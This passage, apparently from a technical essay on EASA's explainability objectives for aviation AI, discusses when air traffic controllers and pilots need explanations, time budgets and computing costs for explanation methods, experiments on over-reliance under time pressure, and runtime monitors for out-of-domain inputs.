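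EASA expects operators with little trust in a system to want more detail. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs), who imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft and a new altitude for the other. However, five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when a controller doubts the advice because the system is new. One controller said that people who distrust a system will be sceptical of its explanations too, while another wanted explanations to become more comfortable with it. Eight interviews are too few to settle the matter, but an applicant who hopes to win over distrustful controllers with longer explanations should test that idea first.

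EXP-17, possibly the most demanding of the objectives, requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid, but EASA does not suggest how. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns AI agents that control traffic in a digital twin of UK en route airspace, proposes that people judge validity when they assess how well the agents plan. This could work when the explanation is the agent's plan, because an assessor can see whether the agent carries it out. It works less well when the explanation gives the agent's reasons, because an assessor may find a false reason plausible.

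### Before, during and after an action

The objectives EXP-15 and EXP-16 deal with timing, but neither specifies a number of seconds. Under EXP-15, the applicant defines when the explanation will be available to the operator, considering how time-critical the situation is, what the operator needs and how the timing affects the operation. Under EXP-16, the applicant designs the system so that the operator can request an explanation, or more detail, when needed.

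Operators get the earliest explanation in training, when they learn how the system works so that they can later explain its behaviour to themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability. For example, a controller who has learned that a conflict assistant predicts slow climbs for heavy aircraft in hot weather could tell why it flagged a heavily loaded aircraft on a hot afternoon, without reading an explanation. Pilots could also learn beforehand how their airline has customised a system.

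Latent explainability takes no time during use, which makes it attractive for urgent situations. But the controller has to guess the reason for a warning from how the model generally behaves. The guess will usually be right for ordinary warnings and is most likely to be wrong for unusual ones, where an explanation would help most. It also depends on the model still behaving as it did when the controller trained with it.

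During operation, the next opportunity to inform operators is before the system acts. EASA wants them to have information at this point if the action will affect the conduct of the operation. Its example is a system that can lower the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance. The crew should know before the wheels come down, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message, so that they can prepare for the change, aren't startled and have time to react. In this example, they mostly need an announcement such as "Undercarriage coming down", which would avoid the surprise without explaining why the system acted at that moment.

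For cooperation at Level 2A, EASA expects the operator to be able to double-check or veto the system's decisions. The time allowed should depend on how much information the operator receives and how critical the action is. If an applicant adds detail to an explanation, the system may therefore have to show it earlier.

While the system is acting, it should provide strategic information, which has a long-term effect on the operation. The more the information concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action. For example, if a cockpit assistant diverts around a storm, it should tell the crew about the first turn before starting it, but it can explain during the turn why it chose the longer of two routes. EASA does not explain this ordering, but it makes sense because the crew can still change the route several minutes later.

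EASA gives four examples of when an explanation may come after the decision or action. The situation may have been too urgent for a real-time explanation. The applicant may have programmed the explanation to come later for some other justified reason. The operator may ask for one, either to understand more or after deliberately putting the AI on hold. The system may also be designed to provide one, to reinforce trust and bring the operator up to date.

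The controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues had similar preferences. During live work, they wanted explanations that they could call up or switch off, and one suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. For later review, they wanted more detail and a replay of the traffic. Seven of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they already agreed with the advice, and the eighth wanted one only on request.

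All eight controllers wanted explanations for written reports, the strongest agreement on any use, although these explanations are not needed urgently. But when they ranked eleven goals by importance, reports came near the bottom, with a median rank of 9.25, while making sure that the advice was safe came first, with a median of 1.5. The differences across all eleven goals were not statistically significant in such a small group, but they suggest that designers should not assume controllers want explanations during live work just because demand for explanations is high.

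### Why urgent situations are an exception

According to EASA, there is "no need or benefit" for the operator in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. EASA gives no reason in that passage. The closest it comes to a reason is in its guidance on EXP-13, which warns that a long explanation loses its value if the operator cannot absorb it. But that guidance still expects a concise explanation in urgent situations, so the two passages are not quite consistent.

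An operator does not need an explanation if training has already settled the response, as when a crew must follow an alert at once, whatever caused it. An explanation does not help if it comes too late to change what the operator does. But some urgent situations meet neither condition. For example, a controller who has 45 seconds and suspects a false warning could make good use of "Slow climb: heavy aircraft, hot day". The sensible reading of the two passages together is that the explanation should get shorter as time runs out, and disappear only when the operator has no time to read it.

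Issue 02 lets the applicant decide when that point comes. Under EXP-15, the applicant could therefore easily avoid giving explanations during a conflict by classifying every conflict as time-critical and explaining afterwards. EXP-16 should limit this, because it requires that the operator be able to get an explanation when needed, but it sets no deadline for providing one.

The newer European drafts keep the principle. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 03 calls for operational explanations at the right moment. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a secondary account, reports that specification DS.AI.170 in NPA 2025-07 would require operational explainability. The article gives the example of a system that suggests conflict resolutions, which would have to explain its reasoning clearly and let controllers override it instantly. EASA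 told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. These sources do not establish how much time an operator must have.

### The time budget

In September 2026, EASA advised Asia-Pacific authorities to ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For explanations, part of the answer is a sum. An operator can use an explanation only if

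T ≥ t_notice + t_compute + t_read + t_decide + t_act

where T is the time from the alert to the last moment at which the operator's action would still work. The terms on the right are the times for noticing the alert, computing the explanation, reading it, deciding what to do and acting.

Take an invented example. A conflict alert appears 90 seconds before two aircraft lose separation, and the manoeuvre that keeps them apart must start 45 seconds before. T is therefore 45 seconds. If noticing the alert, deciding and giving the instruction by radio take 30 seconds together, then

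t_compute + t_read ≤ 45 − 30 = 15 seconds

At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 20-word explanation takes 5 seconds to read, which leaves 10 seconds to compute it. But a controller who is still talking to another pilot may need 40 seconds for the other steps, which leaves only 5 seconds to both compute and read the explanation. The applicant should therefore design for the slow cases, because a design based on average times will often fail when the controller is busy.

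Some steps can overlap, which makes the budget less strict than it looks. The system can start computing as soon as it raises the alert, while the controller has yet to notice it. If noticing takes 5 seconds, an explanation that takes 4 seconds to compute causes no delay at all, and the budget becomes

T ≥ max(t_notice, t_compute) + t_read + t_decide + t_act

An explanation on request, as in EXP-16, loses this advantage if the system starts computing it only when the controller presses the button. A better design would compute an explanation for every alert and display it only to controllers who ask.

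The inequality also treats decision time as fixed, but a good explanation might shorten it by settling a doubt, and a puzzling one might lengthen it by raising a new doubt. If the inequality holds, the controller can read the explanation in time, but reading it may not help.

### What the computing costs

EASA lets applicants take the explanation methods they chose for engineers and certifiers under EXP-03 and reuse them for operators, but some of those methods are far too slow for that. In this example, which again uses invented figures, the conflict model has 30 inputs and one run takes a millisecond. The last column of the table assumes hardware that can do 1,000 runs or steps at once without slowing down.

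| Method | Work needed | One after another | 1,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2³⁰ runs, about 1.07 billion | About 12 days | About 18 minutes |
| Sampled Shapley values | 2,000 sets × 100 background cases = 200,000 runs | 200 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 50 steps of 5 milliseconds | 0.25 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

Exact Shapley values need so many runs because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. The twelve-day estimate is low because it assumes one fixed stand-in value for each absent input. The sampled version tries only 2,000 combinations, or coalitions. It fills in the absent inputs with values from 100 past flights, called background cases, and averages the results. This takes 200 seconds, so the explanation would arrive 110 seconds after the two aircraft had lost separation.

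Integrated gradients easily fits within the time limit. Each step takes longer than an ordinary run of the model because the computer must also calculate the slopes, but 50 steps are enough in this example. The method needs a model with usable slopes, so it would not work on a decision tree, whose output stays flat and then jumps. Its results also depend on the choice of baseline.

Sampling adds noise, so two explanations of the same warning could put the reasons in a different order. In this example, 2,000 coalitions are only about one in every 540,000 possible. With simple random sampling, halving the error takes about four times as many runs. More sophisticated methods can do better, at least on small problems. In *ShapleyOG* (2026), on a language task with 14 inputs, doubling the number of sampled coalitions from 4,096 to 8,192 cut the errors of several methods to a quarter or less. But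 8,192 is half of all the coalitions 14 inputs can form. Sampling half the coalitions for 30 inputs would mean more than 500 million, which is not feasible.

### Ways to make explanations faster

Parallel hardware is the simplest remedy. The explanation loses no fidelity, because the calculation is the same. The assistant would need to carry out only 20 runs at a time to cut the sampled explanation from 200 seconds to 10. An air traffic control centre can put the extra computers in a server room, but an aircraft has less space and power. Both would need enough hardware for the worst moment, when several conflicts need explaining at once.

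**Precomputed explanations** avoid the delay because the program starts work on them before the alert. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes this method for ships that avoid collisions automatically under human supervision. The program simulates the ship and its neighbours five seconds ahead, reruns the route planner on the result, and repeats. When the planner first departs from the autopilot's course in the simulation, the program generates an alternative route and an explanation that contrasts it with the planner's route. The supervisor can then read why the ship will turn before it starts to turn.

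The program explains a forecast, so if a neighbouring ship changes course in the meantime, the supervisor will have read about a manoeuvre that is no longer planned. Predictions get less reliable the further ahead they go, so the program forecasts only a set time ahead. The conflict assistant would require the same compromise. One controller interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, and an aircraft can easily change its rate of climb in that time.

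Precomputing explanations for every pair of aircraft would also be wasteful. A sector with 40 aircraft contains 780 pairs, and at a quarter of a second each, explaining them all once would take more than three minutes. The assistant would do better to explain only the pairs that are close to triggering an alert, and to recompute each explanation when either aircraft's track changes.

**Learned approximations** replace the repeated sampling with a second model trained to predict the slow method's output. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this on two text tasks, judging whether reviews were positive and deciding how pairs of sentences relate. The second model produced an explanation within 50 milliseconds, 400 to 600 times faster than a standard Shapley approximation with 2,000 samples. The standard method therefore took up to 20 or 30 seconds per explanation, which exceeds the hypothetical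 time limit even without counting reading time.

The fast explanations lost considerable fidelity. Their correlation with the reference scores was 0.61 on the reviews and 0.42 on the sentence pairs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A controller could be shown the aircraft's weight as the main reason for a warning when the slow method would have put the temperature first. A conflict model with 30 numerical inputs may be easier to imitate than a language model, but an applicant would have to demonstrate that. Engineers could run the slow method after each alert and record both results to see how often the controller received the wrong reason.

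A learned approximation also has to be trained on slow explanations, which engineers must compute in advance for each model. If the developer later retrains the conflict model but not the approximation, the controller may get explanations of the old model.

A tight deadline can also determine which kind of explanation people get. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values for high-stakes settings and left out others because they could not meet the millisecond deadlines of working risk systems. The versions differ in what they count as an absent input, so they can give different answers even when each is calculated exactly. An applicant who picks a version for its speed should therefore also have to justify it on grounds other than speed.

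For some kinds of model, mathematical shortcuts give nearly exact results. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers models whose output is a product of separate factors, one for each input. On one such statistical model with 396,065 inputs, the method took 0.36 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor, compared with 311 seconds for the exact version. These times exclude some preparatory work. The method guarantees that the error stays within a limit the user sets in advance, here one in a million, apart from rounding and any error in estimating the background cases. It does not cover ordinary neural networks, because they do not split into factors like this. Decision trees have fast exact methods, which is another reason to try them in the conflict assistant.

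**Interpretable models** don't need a separate calculation to produce an explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts by choosing from a ranked library of strategies. Its display links each conflict to its classification, the chosen strategy and the resulting flight-plan changes, and controllers can replay the decision step by step. The designers intend this record for review after a session, but it exists as soon as the agent has decided, so a designer could show the controller one line of it immediately.

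Such a line would come from the steps the agent actually took, but it could become less faithful when the designer shortens the record to fit. "Turned left: first strategy in the library" would be accurate but of little use. "Turned left to pass behind" would be more helpful but might omit the reason the agent rejected a climb. If the applicant has to accept less accurate advice to use an interpretable model, the controller may also have to spend time reading and dismissing more false warnings.

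## Experiments on explanations under time pressure

Researchers have run experiments with air traffic controllers, pilots, students and paid online participants to test whether explanations improve decisions. The results seem to conflict, partly because some studies measured whether participants liked an explanation and others measured whether they caught the system's mistakes.

### Trust, understanding, speed and correct reliance

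Trust is people's confidence in the system, which they usually report on a scale. Understanding is knowing why the system gave its advice, and speed is how quickly people decide. Correct reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Safety depends mostly on correct reliance, which an explanation can reduce even while it improves trust, understanding and speed.

Suppose the conflict assistant proposes 100 manoeuvres, 80 good and 20 bad. A controller decides correctly by accepting a good one or rejecting a bad one. The figures in this table are invented.

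| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 68 |
| Bad advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Advice accepted in total (of 100) | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 72 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

A developer who measured only trust and acceptance would call this explanation a success, although controllers now accept 16 bad manoeuvres instead of 8.

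Accuracy can mislead too. If r is the share of advice that is good, H the share of good advice that people accept and C the share of bad advice that they reject, then

accuracy = r·H + (1 − r)·C

In the table, r is 0.8, H rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and C falls from 0.60 to 0.20. If the assistant were right 98% of the time and H and C changed in the same way, accuracy would rise from 79.6% to 83.7%, even though controllers would catch only a third as many bad manoeuvres as before. The more often the assistant is right, the less average accuracy reflects the rare cases that might cause an accident. A useful study therefore reports H and C separately.

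Over-reliance usually means the share of bad advice that people follow, 1 − C. This includes some mistakes that they would have made without advice. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people to answer before they see the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, uses these first answers to count how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it, and how often they replace a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. However, answering first changes how people use the advice.

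### Controllers with more and less transparent advice

SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, supported two of the most relevant experiments. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the one from the MAHALO project. In Italy and Sweden, 34 controllers supervised an automated agent in a simulated sector, and the researchers analysed data from 32. In each run, the agent detected a conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The controller could accept the heading or change it, and the Swedish group could also reject it. The researchers recorded how long each response took.

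The advice and its display each had three versions. The advice matched the controller's own style, matched the group's average style, or came from a model that optimised the route and ignored controllers' preferences. The display showed only a line for the new heading, the line and a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, or the line, the diagram and a text that gave the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

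The more informative displays had no significant overall effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time, though the data leaned towards a negative effect. Matching the advice to the controller's own style had inconsistent effects. In one Swedish scenario, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to advice based on the group. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice in their own style. The personal models were unreliable because each was based on six examples per type of conflict, and most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way.

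The distance between the aircraft may explain some of this. In the other Italian scenario, the researchers split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. With the most informative display, the median change in separation was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other half. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helped controllers see that they disagreed with the advice.

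If so, lower acceptance may mean the explanation worked, because a controller who can see the system's goal is better able to object. But the researchers included no deliberately bad advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the objections made traffic safer.

The ARTIMATION project tested displays meant to explain more. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic that led to a conflict, studied a proposed solution for up to 60 seconds, then drew their own. The "black box" display showed the solution with the instructions to give. A heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with alternatives and the last moment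 at which the solution would still work.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. The extra material did not improve reported understanding. On hard conflicts, participants rated all three displays 3.44 out of 5 on average for "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated". Experts complained that the heat map hid important information on the radar and that the storyboard could distract a controller from other traffic. Students were more open to the heat map, and participants saw more use for the detailed displays in training and planning.

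These results are participants' opinions of how much each tool would help them, and the researchers did not report how many solutions were good or bad. The black box may also have had an advantage because it resembled the tools that controllers already use. In the user study in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, people who supervised automatic collision avoidance for ships liked explanations that compared the chosen route with an alternative, although they reported more workload.

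### Pilots who diverted to a full airport

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether professional pilots would follow flawed advice. In a simulator, 32 pilots each chose an airport for three diversions, caused by an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of Hamburg airport. There was no fixed time limit, but the heart attack was very urgent and the airport closure was not. The pilots had to announce their decisions but did not fly the diversions.

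Eight pilots worked with a plain table of airports. Another eight also got up to three recommendations, with yellow highlights where an airport barely met the system's criteria and red where it failed them. A third group had the highlights throughout the flight but no recommendations. The last eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations once an emergency began.

In the Hamburg scenario, the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the many other aircraft that would also go there, and Hanover was filling up. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. One of the eight pilots with the plain table did so, compared with six of the eight with recommendations only, four with highlights only and three with both. Only the increase from one to six was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and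 its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

The highlights were a kind of explanation, since they showed which criteria each airport failed. They did not protect pilots from bad advice, because the missing factor was not among the criteria. They also did harm, because the system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore, although they considered the runways perfectly usable. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve, while far fewer asked how it weighted the criteria.

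The effect on speed depended on the emergency. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. For the heart attack, recommendations alone saved no time, but pilots who had also used the highlights before the emergency were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations (p = 0.07). Many had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation first.

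This is some evidence for giving information before an emergency. But no group received recommendations without highlights, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. The only clearly flawed recommendation came in the least urgent scenario, so haste did not cause the over-reliance.

### Students with 25 seconds to decide

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, 2024) reports a cleaner test. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had at most 25 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, along with conditions such as rain on the route. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

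For half the missions, the aid showed only the weight it gave each criterion. For the other half, it also showed its score for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so an attentive student could spot the error.

Half the students saw no information about the aid's confidence. Among them, the fuller display raised the share of good advice accepted from 85% to 91%, while the share of bad advice rejected barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Average trust rose from 2.29 to 2.58 out of 5, and the time for a correct decision fell from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. Since 75% of the advice was good, overall accuracy, calculated with the formula above, was about 82% without the fuller display and 86.5% with it.

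Students became readier to agree with the aid, but this wasn't simply blind agreement, which would have made them reject less of the bad advice. Researchers often separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(1 − C)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that people distinguish better between good and bad advice, however inclined they are to say yes. It rose from 1.79 to 2.18. Still, the fuller display didn't help students catch more of the aid's mistakes, even though it made those mistakes visible.

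The other students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant it was 90% or 60% likely to be right. This information had no overall benefit. Students rejected only 64% of the aid's bad advice when it was highly confident, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident. An aid that is 60% likely to be right is still worth following if there is no time to check, so the lower label gave them little reason to change their choice.

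Confidence labels might help more when the gap in accuracy between high- and low-confidence advice is larger. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an older experiment on in-flight icing in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but some rejected every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that displaying the AI's certainty significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice, while text and visual explanations did not.

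Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used the same kind of task to compare time limits of 25 and 12 seconds. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Time pressure can also make people rely more on advice. In a pathology task, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

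### Before the person's own answer, afterwards or on request

Operators who see the advice first may never form their own opinion. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), with 316 online participants who spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. The AI named the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. It explained its choice with an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules.

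One group of participants had no AI help. A second saw the AI's advice and explanation together with each puzzle, and a third saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture. Half the participants also saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut them off. In the table, choosing the best medicine scores 1 and choosing the second-best scores 0.5. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best advice that participants followed.

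| | Score, no timer | Seconds | Over-reliance | Score, timer | Seconds | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI before own answer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| AI after own answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the timing of the advice made no significant difference. With timers, participants who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it later, but they followed 59% of the poor advice instead of 44%. Scores were about the same either way. A controller with only 15 seconds to spare, as in the time budget worked out earlier, would have to use nearly all of that time to make fewer mistakes of this kind.

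Swaroop and colleagues also compared participants who over-relied more with those who over-relied less, and found a difference not visible in the averages. Within the mixed group under time pressure, the heavier over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others were no more accurate when they had to answer first. This analysis was exploratory, so it justifies another experiment, but not a cockpit design that sorts pilots into these two types.

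An earlier experiment with 159 participants alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose from 51% to 56% in the timed blocks, a rise that was not statistically significant. But participants who had worked with a timer kept their faster habits in later blocks without one. If operators do the same, a routine they learn in busy periods could persist when they have time to check.

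Neither experiment included advice without an explanation, so Swaroop and colleagues cannot say what the explanation contributed. Their experiments show the effect of the timing of the combined advice and explanation.

EASA wants operators to be able to request explanations, and the controllers in ARTIMATION also preferred tools on demand. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose between the brief and the fuller display in the task with uninhabited vehicles. Participants chose the fuller one on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have more serious consequences. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over a fixed display. Even when it was always on, the fuller display did not improve accuracy in these two experiments, although it shortened decisions. When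 the researchers pooled their studies with this task, the fuller display did better than the brief one on accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

A button for explanations may therefore satisfy operators without improving their decisions. Operators must also notice when they need an explanation, and bad advice that looks ordinary gives them no reason to press the button. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead explores showing a supporting explanation only when the person's trust is low. For a controller, the system would have to estimate trust within seconds, and supporting explanations would not help someone who trusts the system too much.

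The format of an explanation also affects how long people take to decide. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small screens and found that all of them delayed people's choices. A structured explanation added less than half the delay of ordinary prose and improved reported understanding almost as much.

### What separates helpful explanations from harmful ones

The best evidence for live explanations is Tatasciore's experiment with 131 students. The same students used both displays under a strict time limit, and the fuller display made them faster and more accurate without making them accept more bad advice. The best evidence against live explanations comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which compared predictions shown alone with explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more often,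 but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The study measured response times but did not test time pressure, so its results may not hold for urgent decisions, although the pilots' experience with Hanover is consistent with them.

The difference most plausibly depends on whether people can check the explanation against something else. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Tatasciore's students could compare the aid's graph with the map. Readers of persuasive prose have only the argument, and the pilots could not compare the highlights with traffic data the system lacked.

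The conflict assistant's explanation "Slow climb: heavy aircraft, hot day" is useful if the controller can catch an error in it by seeing elsewhere on the screen that the aircraft is light. An explanation such as "This manoeuvre offers the safest solution" gives the controller nothing to check and might only make bad advice more convincing.

Even an explanation that people can check may do little to expose mistakes, as the almost unchanged rejection rate in Tatasciore's experiment shows. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studied advice from a model that combines several types of data, found a similar pattern. People relied appropriately on the AI in 61.8% of cases with advice alone, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice based on each type of data. But the gains came from people following the AI more often, not from getting better at telling good advice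 from bad. When they overrode the AI, its advice had been correct about two thirds of the time. More agreement is a benefit when a system is usually right, but it doesn't provide the independent check that is the main reason to keep a human in the decision.

Attention is another likely condition. In an eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people liked explanations and spent more time looking at them, but less time looking at the schedule itself. Their confidence and the rate at which they accepted advice did not change significantly. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) raises the possibility that people consider the presence of an explanation more than its content. A scheduler can look back at the plan a minute later, but a controller who reads an explanation while two other aircraft converge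 may not get the chance, so the safest place for a short reason is probably beside the aircraft on the radar screen.

### How far the results apply to real operators

Students and online participants may rely on AI more than professionals do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online workers'. But when written reasoning was the only explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly. Expertise seems to give people some protection against following wrong AI answers, though perhaps least when the AI argues for them fluently.

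Professionals also have more to lose from a mistake than people in an experiment, but this may not make them more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, although the evidence was weak. Participants who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject correct advice. If that holds for controllers, extra seconds would reduce errors from following wrong advice but increase errors from rejecting correct advice.

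Studies of experts in other industries provide some support for live explanations. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three studies with licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators, where displays showed what the automation was doing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this work among several expert studies, including one on ship navigation, that generally found better performance with greater transparency. These results are encouraging because the tasks were much closer to real work than a choice between two vehicles. However, a display of what a valve controller is doing is simpler and easier to verify than an explanation of why a neural network expects a slow climb.

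In aviation, the main problem is the number of people tested with bad advice. Suppose controllers reject 60% of bad manoeuvres without an explanation and 75% with one, a difference that any authority would care about. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, when each controller meets one bad manoeuvre, a study that compares two groups needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

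controllers in each group. Zhang and colleagues had eight pilots per group. Researchers could manage with fewer people if each met ten bad manoeuvres, but a controller who sees ten in one afternoon will be much more suspicious than one who sees a single bad manoeuvre in a month.

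## Warnings and handovers when there is no time to explain

An aircraft on final approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so at 200 feet the crew has about 17 seconds before touchdown. If the runway detector fails at that height, the pilots have no time to read how it weighed the features of the image. They could still take in a few words or a symbol:

- a confidence value, such as "Runway position: low confidence"
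- an alert that conditions have left the operational design domain, such as "Sun too low for camera landing"
- the object that triggered the system's action, such as a box around the lights that the detector took for the runway edge
- the next action, such as "Go around", which means to abandon the landing and climb away

None of these describes how the detector works. But EASA treats feedback from monitoring as contributing to operational explainability, and in the last seconds it may be the only contribution the crew can use.

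### What EASA asks of monitors

Four objectives in Issue 02 set out what the system must be able to measure. EXP-04 requires it to indicate how much confidence to place in the model's output, based on actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires it to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. EXP-06 requires it to monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits, and EXP-07 requires it to monitor whether the confidence from EXP-04 stays at the level specified for operation.

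For the runway detector, a check under EXP-05 might test brightness and visibility. A check under EXP-06 might reject four corners that do not form a plausible runway, and one under EXP-07 might raise an alert when confidence falls below 0.9.

Because EXP-05 includes the word "distribution", monitors can find a problem even when every landing is within the permitted range. For example, if 40% of landings take place at dusk and the developer assumed 5%, the distribution is wrong. An engineer should know that, but a pilot on one of those approaches can't act on it, so only some of what the monitors find belongs in the cockpit.

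Two further objectives concern the operator. Under EXP-18, training and instructions include procedures for handling the monitors' possible outputs. Under EXP-19, the operator receives information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action. EASA does not specify how many seconds of warning are enough or what rate of false alarms is acceptable. It applies the monitoring objectives again when an applicant moves an approved model to another airport, which makes sense because an alert threshold that works well at one airport may work badly at another.

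### From an input to an alert

A monitor turns each input into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some scores measure uncertainty, for example by how far several separately trained networks disagree. Others measure novelty, which is how unlike the training data an input is. A common novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

z is a list of numbers that describes the current input, and μ is the average of z over the training data. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With images, engineers usually take z from inside the network, because raw pixels describe a scene poorly.

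Take the conflict assistant and just two of its inputs, altitude u and speed v, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Aircraft tend to fly faster when they are higher, so suppose the correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (u² − 1.8uv + v²) / 0.19

An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in both altitude and speed gets D² = 2.4. One at the same altitude but 1.5 standard deviations slower than average gets D² = 45, because that combination hardly ever occurs in the training data. A check on the range of each input would accept both aircraft, since neither the altitude nor the speeds are unusual by themselves.

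If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, D² will exceed a threshold t for a fraction e^(−t/2) of ordinary inputs. An engineer who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs would set t at 9.2, and only the slow aircraft would trigger an alert. Extreme cases are more common in real traffic than under a bell curve, so setting the threshold from recorded flights would be safer.

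With so few inputs, the assistant can work out which combination raised the novelty score and display "Unusually slow for this altitude", which the controller can check on the radar screen. "Novelty score 45" would mean nothing to a controller. When the inputs are hundreds of numbers from inside an image network, there may be no phrase that describes the combination that raised the score.

### When unusual conditions are rare

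Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for a network that locates the corners of a runway. The network divides each image into 256 patches, and they described its internal numbers for each patch as a mixture of a few patterns from a dictionary of 512. They classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across four image sources, as runway edges and threshold markings should. They classed the rest, such as haze and colour, as style. The monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has detected the features needed to locate the corners.

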